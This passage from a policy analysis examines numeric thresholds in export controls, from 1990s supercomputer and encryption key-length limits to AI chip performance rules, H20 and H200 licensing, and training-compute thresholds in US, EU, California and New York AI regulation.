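An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. This was two and a half times the limit the President announced in August 2000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available. GAO showed one such cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in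 India, a tier 3 country. It concluded that the control system was "ineffective".

A Stanford University team that the Defense and Commerce Departments commissioned in 1995 had already warned that clustering would make high-performance computing harder to control. The government first used clusters to justify a limit in January 2001, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited them in raising the limit to 85,000.

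A cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer, however. Livermore's analysts estimated that commercial clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best parallel machines of the time. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, although this mattered less where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems could not be divided into parts that ran at the same time. Multiplying one machine's MTOPS rating by the number of machines also overstated a cluster's performance, because it ignored the time the machines spent exchanging results.

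GAO described several replacements for MTOPS. Regulators could count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could use a standard test program such as Linpack, but the result changed with the operating system, and designers could tailor machines to the test. Another proposal would have controlled any computer fast enough for the published list of the world's 500 most powerful machines. The threshold would have risen as computers improved, but it too rated a complete system, so a buyer could avoid the control by importing the parts.

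### The case for keeping the limits

The limits could improve security without stopping every foreign weapons programme. A licence let officials set conditions on where a computer was installed and how its owner used it, and even an imperfect limit could make a military programme slower and more expensive.

GAO's 2002 report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS contains evidence for this case. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, had judged in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. According to another government assessment, simulation could replace the live tests and large manufacturing operations that intelligence agencies rely on to detect weapons programmes. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own needs.

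Computer companies argued that foreign competitors would take the market if the American limit stayed low. They told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. The auditors contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had received just 16 licence applications in 2001 for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15 of them. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on its 1998 review, had also found no sales lost to foreign suppliers in tier 3 and no unrestricted foreign source there of machines above 2,000 MTOPS. The companies were right that chips would keep improving, but the auditors found at least twice that officials had accepted claims about the market on too little evidence.

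The State Department replied in 2002 that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively, regardless of the gaps in the President's report. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine. Both positions are partly right, because a country with good engineers could reach high performance without importing a controlled machine, but with more work and worse results on some problems. The limits mostly denied buyers reliability and convenience, which had some value, but less than one would expect from the MTOPS figures.

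Licence conditions were also hard to enforce. In January 2002 more than 700 checks on exported computers in China were outstanding, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000. They agreed to the higher figure that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) then extended the new limit to the general control list, so computers up to 190,000 needed no licence except for embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

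### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which Wassenaar members had approved the previous December. The new formula counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific simulation. For a computer with n processors:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

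R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. To qualify as one, a processor must have built-in instructions for this, at least two vector units, and at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers.

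BIS chose the weights after comparing what share of peak speed different machines reached on applications of interest. Vector supercomputers did best, and the bureau considered them more valuable for national security. It described the 0.3 weight for other machines as a rough approximation because their efficiency varied widely. A processor with seven suitable registers instead of eight would receive a third of the weight, so the precise definition left manufacturers some room to lower a processor's weight by redesigning it.

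The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through several machines. One uses AMD Opteron processors that run at 2.6 gigahertz and complete two qualifying operations per cycle:

- each processor's rate is 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0052 trillion operations per second;
- its weighted rating is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT;
- a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 such processors rates 1,024 × 0.00156, or about 1.6 WT.

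This Cray exceeded the limit of 0.75 WT, so an exporter needed a licence to send it to a tier 3 country. By the same calculation, a computer needed 481 Opterons to pass the limit, but only 47 of the vector processors used in the Cray X1E, another machine in the guide. Each X1E processor was about three and a half times as fast as an Opteron but counted for more than ten times as much toward the limit.

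If the same 1,024 Opterons sit in 256 ordinary servers joined by Ethernet, the standard office network, the rating falls to 0.00624 WT, under one percent of the limit. The rules add processors together only when special hardware connects them or they share memory, so an Ethernet cluster of any size gets the rating of its fastest single server, which here has four processors.

Adopting APP thus officially left ordinary clusters outside the control. BIS acknowledged that Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and it set the threshold at 0.75 WT with their capacity in mind. The control was aimed more narrowly at machines such as those the Defense and Energy Departments used for advanced research and simulation. This was more honest than claiming to restrict computing power in general. Auditors were still unsatisfied with the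 evidence, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report did not fully meet the legal requirements.

American regulations, which CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, still require licence applications for computers to state an APP figure, and AMD (2026) publishes the values for its server processors. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it handles shorter numbers. This rule removed the inflated ratings of the 1990s, but it made APP a poor measure of AI chips, which do most of their calculations in shorter formats.

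### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption controls applied a numerical limit to software, based on the length of the key in bits. An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, and someone without the key can try every possible value until one works. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many as a 56-bit key. These figures apply to symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message.

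Key length seemed an excellent legal criterion because the programmer chose it, it was the same on every computer, and an official could check it in the code. It measured an encryption method's strength only if the method had no other weakness, but it was a reasonable proxy for well-designed methods.

Until the end of 1996, the US government treated most encryption software as munitions. Under a 1992 arrangement, companies could readily export mass-market software that used certain encryption methods with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. At the end of 1996, the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let authorities with legal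 permission obtain the key.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) supported the limits. Intelligence agencies could read weakly encrypted traffic in bulk, and strong encryption built into ordinary products would protect foreign governments and criminals who would never have bought a separate encryption device. The FBI feared that strong encryption would make court-approved wiretaps useless. In 1996, a National Research Council committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but it recommended making 56-bit products easy to export because businesses and private citizens also needed protection.

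Software companies replied that foreign customers would not buy deliberately weak products and could get strong ones elsewhere. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An Australian programmer distributed a free program, Fortify, that restored full-strength encryption to exported copies of Netscape's browser. The export rules also exempted printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

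Meanwhile, faster hardware made the permitted keys easier to break. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key from Netscape's export version in about eight days, using computers at universities and research institutes. A graduate student at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours in January 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every 64-bit key would have taken six and a half years with one such machine, or about 24 days with a hundred.

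As computers became faster, a fixed MTOPS limit covered more and more ordinary machines, which increased the burden on exporters. A fixed key length continued to allow the same encryption products, but they protected their users less and less. Raising the limit helped in both cases, but a key long enough to protect users was also too long for the intelligence agencies to break, so no key length could satisfy both sides.

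The US government first made exceptions for particular customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), a September interim rule, eased exports to banks and other financial institutions in many countries, regardless of key length. In December 1998, Wassenaar members lifted controls on symmetric encryption with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The United States dropped its key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of that month.

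In January 2000 the bureau stopped using key length as the main limit on commercial exports. Companies could sell retail encryption products of any key length to almost every country after a single technical review. Whether a product was "retail" depended largely on how the company sold it and whether buyers could easily alter its encryption. Companies could also sell other strong encryption products to private customers after review, but still needed licenses to sell them to many foreign governments. Exporters had to report certain sales afterwards. Developers who published source code only had to notify the government and provide a copy or its internet address. In December 2000, Wassenaar members removed their 64-bit limit on mass-market products.

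Under the new system, officials received information about products but could no longer veto most sales. Exporters had to classify both the product and the customer, which was more complicated than applying a numerical threshold, but they did not have to weaken what they sold. The control lists still use 56 bits as the key length above which symmetric encryption may be controlled, subject to broad exemptions.

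Weak encryption designed to meet the export rules remained in use after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted "export-grade" connections using 512-bit RSA keys, a different type of key that the 1990s rules had also limited. An attacker could trick some modern browsers into using one of these keys, break it and read the traffic. The researchers called the attack FREAK, and browser makers had to issue fixes about 15 years after the rule that created the weakness had ended.

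## Performance thresholds for AI chips since 2022

In the 1990s the United States limited computer exports by the speed of the complete machine. In October 2022 it applied the same idea to individual chips. BIS added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List for fast integrated circuits, and entry 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. It wanted to restrict China's access to computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send these items to China, and officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a good reason to approve.

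### The October 2022 test

Entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, counting traffic in both directions over all its connections except those to volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It also had to reach a processing score of 4,800:

processing score = bit length × TOPS

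TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Exporters calculated a chip's score by multiplying the highest TOPS the manufacturer advertised by the bit length of the numbers processed. If a chip handled several number formats, they used the format with the highest score. BIS gave the example of 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers or 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers, each of which scores 4,800. A chip can usually process twice as many numbers if they are half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives it about the same score in either format.

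The transfer condition had a sound technical basis. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting. The condition also left out fast chips that mostly work alone, such as those in gaming computers.

Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, scored 4,992 and had 600 GB/s links, so the new entry barely covered it. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with 400 GB/s links, and later the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower links. According to CSET, chip designers made such versions by disabling interconnect channels or computing cores, and Intel did the same with some of its AI chips. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it outside the entry.

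Good engineers were able to reduce the handicap of slower links. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to limit the time lost in communication.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the transfer condition in October 2023, after learning that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. The revised entry, in force from that November, uses two measures:

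TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP.

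The new formula also settled some disputes about how to count operations. Companies had complained that the 2022 text did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The 2022 text also based bit length on the longest input or output. Many chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading could have quadrupled their score. The 2023 version bases bit length only on the inputs to the multiplication. It also ignores the higher rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros, which is known as sparse operation. Nvidia's headline figures for the H100 assume sparse operation and are twice the rate that counts towards TPP.

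BIS added density because manufacturers could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling more, smaller chips. For example, the H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia divided this design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But performance and area would shrink together, so the density would still be 19.4 and the entry would cover all four chips. Nvidia would have to divide the design into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, to get below 1,600, where the density limit starts to apply. A buyer would then need ten connected chips to replace one H100, which would cost more and lose time to communication between chips.

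A manufacturer can also lower density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon. This is expensive because the entry's definition of die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures used in advanced manufacturing. Adding cheap silicon from an older process therefore does not lower the density.

The two measures create an upper band, paragraph 3A090.a, and a lower band, 3A090.b:

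| TPP | Outside the entry | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

An exporter could ship data-centre chips in the lower band to China under a licence exception after giving BIS notice. Officials had 25 days to review the notice and could refuse. Data-centre chips in the upper band needed a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries because it worried that chips would reach China through them, but it expected to approve most applications for those countries.

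Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside the entry if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the exporter could use the same notice procedure. BIS intended this to stop the entry from gradually covering ordinary chips as they improved, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was already over the limit with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

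### Six chips under the two tests

The next table applies both tests to the manufacturers' published specifications. TPP is the 16-bit rate without sparsity, multiplied by 16. The die area is 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the H100, H20 and H200. AMD builds the MI325X from several dies, but its TPP puts it in the upper band at any density. The H20, H200 and MI325X came out after the first test lapsed, so their results under it are hypothetical.

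| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Not covered (links) | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered (score) | Not covered |
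| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | – | 896 | 6,000 | Covered | 3A090.a |

The A100 is at or just above every main limit. Its total processing performance is 4,992, against a limit of 4,800. Its link speed equals the old limit of 600 GB/s, and its performance density of 6.04 is 2% above the limit of 5.92. Neither version of the entry mentions the A100, but BIS very probably used it as the benchmark.

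Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 revision. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 minimum for one half of the lower band, and its density of 2.91 is below the 3.2 minimum for the other. Nvidia used the same large die as in the H100 and disabled much of its computing capacity. This lowered the density as well as the TPP, because disabled circuits still count as die area. The density thresholds made it harder to sell many small, fast chips, but they still allowed a large chip with much of its capacity disabled.

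### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Neither version of the test measures how quickly a chip can read its own memory. The 2022 transfer rate excluded traffic to volatile memory, and TPP counts only arithmetic. This omission was tolerable for training, which involves a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, but it mattered much more for running a finished model.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory, but it performs only about two operations on each weight. A model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second with this model. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 48 tokens. Producing 57 tokens takes about 8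 trillion operations, under 3% of what the H20 can do in a second with 8-bit numbers. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 at this task, although its TPP is only 15% as high.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can use each weight for several answers after reading it once. It also shrinks when a model reads a long prompt, which depends more on arithmetic. TPP still greatly understates the H20's usefulness for running models. It may also understate the chip's usefulness for training, because developers now improve models partly by having them write large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones.

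In December 2024, BIS began controlling memory as a separate component by adding paragraph 3A090.c, which covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed next to AI processors. The paragraph applies to stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of area. It makes it harder for Chinese manufacturers to buy memory for their own chips. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor whose main function is computing, so the H20 remained uncontrolled.

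In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also applied to chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

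The government did all this without changing the limits in 3A090, and the H20 still fell outside the entry under both formulas. The requirement corrected a real omission, but companies could no longer rely on a chip's data sheet to determine whether export restrictions applied.

### The limits of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed, and was the first published rule for these chips to set a memory bandwidth threshold for complete processors. It left the H200 in 3A090.a, so exporters still need a licence. If a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, officials now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

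The rule gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips below both limits but does not explain how BIS chose the figures. The specifications suggest an answer:

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |

The MI325X is 82 points below the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit AMD's chip, with the H200 well below them. Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chip, the B200, is well above both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. BIS could have set the TPP limit at 25,000 or 30,000 and still separated these three chips in the same way. The limits reflect which products the administration was willing to let companies sell and, like the computer limits of the 1990s, have no fixed connection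 with danger.

BIS drafted the memory bandwidth limit with the expectation that manufacturers might redesign their chips. Total bandwidth includes memory packaged with the processor and memory mounted separately. It excludes memory that the chip reaches through its general links only if the exporter has counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, so the bandwidth is counted wherever the manufacturer puts the memory. The applicant must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, none of which has a limit, and explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch.

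Several other conditions apply to case-by-case review:

- the chips must go from the United States to users in China or Macau, so shipments from third countries keep the presumption of denial;
- an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States;
- exports must not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American customers;
- the combined TPP of the units sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of that sold for use in the United States.

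The last condition makes special Chinese versions almost useless, because a chip sold only in China has no American sales, and a limit of half its American sales would be zero. A chip like the H20 could easily satisfy both numerical limits and still fail this condition. Laboratory testing is another improvement on the earlier rules, which relied on the manufacturer's advertised figures.

Few H200 chips reached mainland China. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there by late February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The first limited deliveries arrived by August under case-by-case Chinese import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). American licences were understood to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 units each, but most of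 these had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The American limits allowed these sales, but Beijing and Nvidia determined how many chips arrived.

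### General-purpose processors

Entry 3A090 applies to any integrated circuit that reaches its limits, including types that BIS may not have had in mind. CSET examined more than 900 AI chips and found that some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, reached the 2023 limits. Companies could apparently export thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors after giving notice. Three processors from the start-up Tachyum and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence.

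A note to the entry lists graphics processors, neural processors and many other types, but not CPUs. BIS updated a neighbouring entry for less powerful chips at the same time, and that entry does list CPUs. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the limits for years. CPUs reached the limits because designers had added units for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The D1 is a weak example of a chip controlled unintentionally, however, since Tesla designed it to train neural networks.

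Working out a CPU's TPP takes more judgement than the formula suggests. CPU makers rarely publish a TOPS figure, so an exporter has to multiply the number of cores, the operations that each core completes per cycle, and the number of cycles per second. The last figure depends on whether the exporter uses the base clock speed or the faster speed that all cores can reach together. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ shows how much this matters. It has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, on about 1,526 square millimetres of silicon:

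- at the base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so it is outside the entry;
- at the all-core speed of 2.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density 2.0, so it is in the lower band.

CSET used the all-core speed where it was available, which fits the entry's instruction to take the highest theoretical rate. CSET still recommended that BIS publish a standard method for CPUs.

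The case for excluding CPUs is mainly commercial. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, and customers there might switch to Chinese processors if they feared losing access to American ones. CSET also expected Intel and AMD to easily make compliant versions by disabling the matrix units. Intel had already disabled a similar feature on one of its 2021 processors for other reasons.

However, Alibaba's cloud business was advertising the newer Xeons as an alternative to specialised chips for running AI models. If Chinese companies ran more models on CPUs, they could reserve their scarce AI chips for training. The entry therefore caught these processors by accident, but there was some reason to control them. BIS could keep most of the benefit and spare ordinary servers by controlling only CPUs with active matrix units. Manufacturers would bring about roughly the same result anyway by switching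 those units off.

BIS told companies that it does not classify routers, switches or DNA-sequencing machines as computers, so entry 4A090 does not cover them even if they contain a chip over the limit. A general-purpose computer is controlled if it contains even one such chip.

### Legal avoidance, smuggling and the industry's objections

Defenders of the 2023 revision can claim that it ended legal avoidance and left smuggling as the main way for Chinese companies to get advanced chips. The revision ended the sale of A800s and H800s, and no manufacturer has since found a way to sell a chip with the H100's processing speed in China without a licence. Smuggling was probably the main source of chips of that class in China until 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024,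 with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The claim is too strong for computing power in general. Nvidia designed the H20 to be legal to export and sold it in large numbers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected Nvidia to ship more than a million in 2024. By TPP, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, which is close to the middle estimate for smuggling if every smuggled chip was as fast as an H100. By memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.2 million H100s, more than eight times the smuggled supply. Legal purchases were therefore probably the larger source of capacity for running models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

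Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship anything to the customer. A commenter had warned BIS about this before the 2023 revision, and BIS replied that it shared the concern. BIS did not restrict the practice until November 2026, when it introduced a licence requirement for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

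A third route was to order chips from a foreign factory under another company's name. In 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in an AI processor made by Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. A factory can't easily confirm a chip's TPP or how the customer will market it, but it can estimate the transistor count from the design. BIS therefore added a note to 3A090.a in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Factories must now presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless, for example, BIS has approved the designer, or a trusted company packages the chip and it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

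The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on. Both changes suggest officials still considered diversion a serious problem three years after the 2023 revision.

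Some companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the 2022 rule was so complicated that only a few specialists could follow it, and that cautious firms would stop legitimate sales. The formulas in the 2023 rule addressed part of this complaint, although the rule added to the confusion in at least one place. In reply to a question about the transfer rate, BIS said it was keeping that condition, but the revised entry does not contain it.

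Another commenter argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips. BIS accepted that this was true of some weapons but replied that the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons need the best chips available. This is a fair answer for a rule about training and simulation, but a TPP limit is an indirect measure, because it restricts the means of designing weapons and developing AI models, and BIS has to infer the military effect.

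The most important objection is that the controls cost American companies sales and help their Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). American companies did lose sales, and James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated China's market by August 2026. It is less clear how much of this the American limits caused. Beijing restricted H200 imports in 2026 even though Washington had approved ten buyers and Chinese companies were short of computing power. The earlier controls may have strengthened China's wish for independence, but by then a higher American threshold could not win back customers that Beijing was keeping away.

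## Training compute as the test for which AI models are covered

Limits on chips restrict the means of developing AI but don't apply to a model once someone has trained it. To cover the models themselves, lawmakers and officials have mostly relied on training compute. The American export control on model weights and the laws of California and New York all use the same threshold as President Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's.

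### Why drafters chose compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that developers of large models set a "compute budget" at the outset. A rule based on compute can therefore apply before anyone can test the model. Compute is also relatively easy to measure, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to a model's ability. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as developers increase parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe these laws as the bedrock of compute thresholds. BIS claimed only that, for a fixed model architecture, more compute goes with better performance, which makes compute "a reasonable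 proxy". The condition matters because a developer with better methods can get more ability from the same number of operations. BIS promised to consider other measures as they became available.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses several alternatives to a raw count of training compute. One, "effective compute", adjusts the count for better algorithms, but this requires an agreed figure for algorithmic progress. A parameter count doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model.

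### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

BIS derived the factor of 6 in the technical notes to its export entry. When a model processes a token, it multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, for two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes four more.

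A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American thresholds. The same model would pass the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American ones after about 42 trillion.

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only those, because the thresholds are measured in operations and an idle parameter requires none. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Including all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

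A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware records, by multiplying the chips' running time by the speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, at around 40% of the chips' peak speed. This comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 15% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The hours may include later training and time lost to failures.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A model that its developer estimates at 8 × 10^24 could therefore be just over the threshold. Few models are close enough to the threshold for this margin of error to matter.

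### Reporting and safety duties

Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training activities, their protection against theft, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

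The 10^26 threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order gave it 90 days to do. BIS proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed them, so the threshold stayed in place until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 and about 20 above 10^25, the European threshold.

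The legal test in the EU AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Providers can usually predict this from their compute budget, so the duty can arise before training begins. To help decide whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply at all, the Commission uses a lower threshold of more than 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video.

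California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and limits. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Larger developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

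New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

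### The export control on model weights

Entry 4E091 was the only one of these rules that required permission. From January 2025 an exporter nominally needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations to any country. Officials would apply a presumption of denial unless the destination was one of 18 close allies. A licence exception also let companies based in the United States or those 18 places store weights in most other countries, if the site met certain security standards. The rule placed no new restrictions on customers using the models over the internet, wherever they were.

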